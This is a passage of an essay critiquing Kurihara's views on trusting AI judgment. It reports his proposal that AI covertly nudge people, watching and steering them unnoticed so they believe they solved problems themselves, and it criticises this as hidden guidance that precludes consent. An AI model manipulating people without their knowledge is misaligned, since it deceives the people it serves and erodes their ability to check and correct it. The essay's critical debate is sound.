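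Kurihara expects trust in AI to grow slowly. People would first accept its judgment on easy problems, find that the results were good, and move on to harder ones. He considers it impossible to follow the detailed workings of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so he thinks AI should instead explain its reasons in terms that people understand. If people then choose to follow its judgment, he argues, nobody has forced them, and they are better off than someone who already follows a smartphone's instructions without noticing.

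This answer has two difficulties. First, Lavender's operators, as he describes them, also came to trust a system because its results seemed good, and then stopped checking. A record of success can justify trust, but it also leads people to stop testing whether the trust is still deserved. Second, an AI that acted in people's interest would reduce the danger, but its users would still need enough independent judgment to tell whether it was doing so.

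The other difficulty comes from Kurihara's hopes for society. He thinks people cannot solve problems such as war and global warming by themselves, because what is good for a society often hurts some of its members, and politicians are individuals who answer to other individuals. He believes an autonomous AI could propose drastic measures without hesitation, while still taking individual interests into account. His model for this is the Buddha in *Journey to the West*, who lets the Monkey King fly to the end of the world and then reveals that he never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara thinks revealing this was a mistake. Ideally, in his view, AI would watch over people and gently steer them, whether or not they noticed, and they would believe they had solved their problems themselves.

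Kurihara acknowledges that propaganda uses the same methods as nudges. But his defence of entrusting decisions to AI depends on people making that choice knowingly, and they cannot consent to guidance that is hidden from them. He could defend part of the idea if people first agreed openly to be nudged and could later withdraw their agreement. To withdraw it sensibly, however, they would have to notice when the guidance was going wrong, which requires the ability to think that he fears they are losing.
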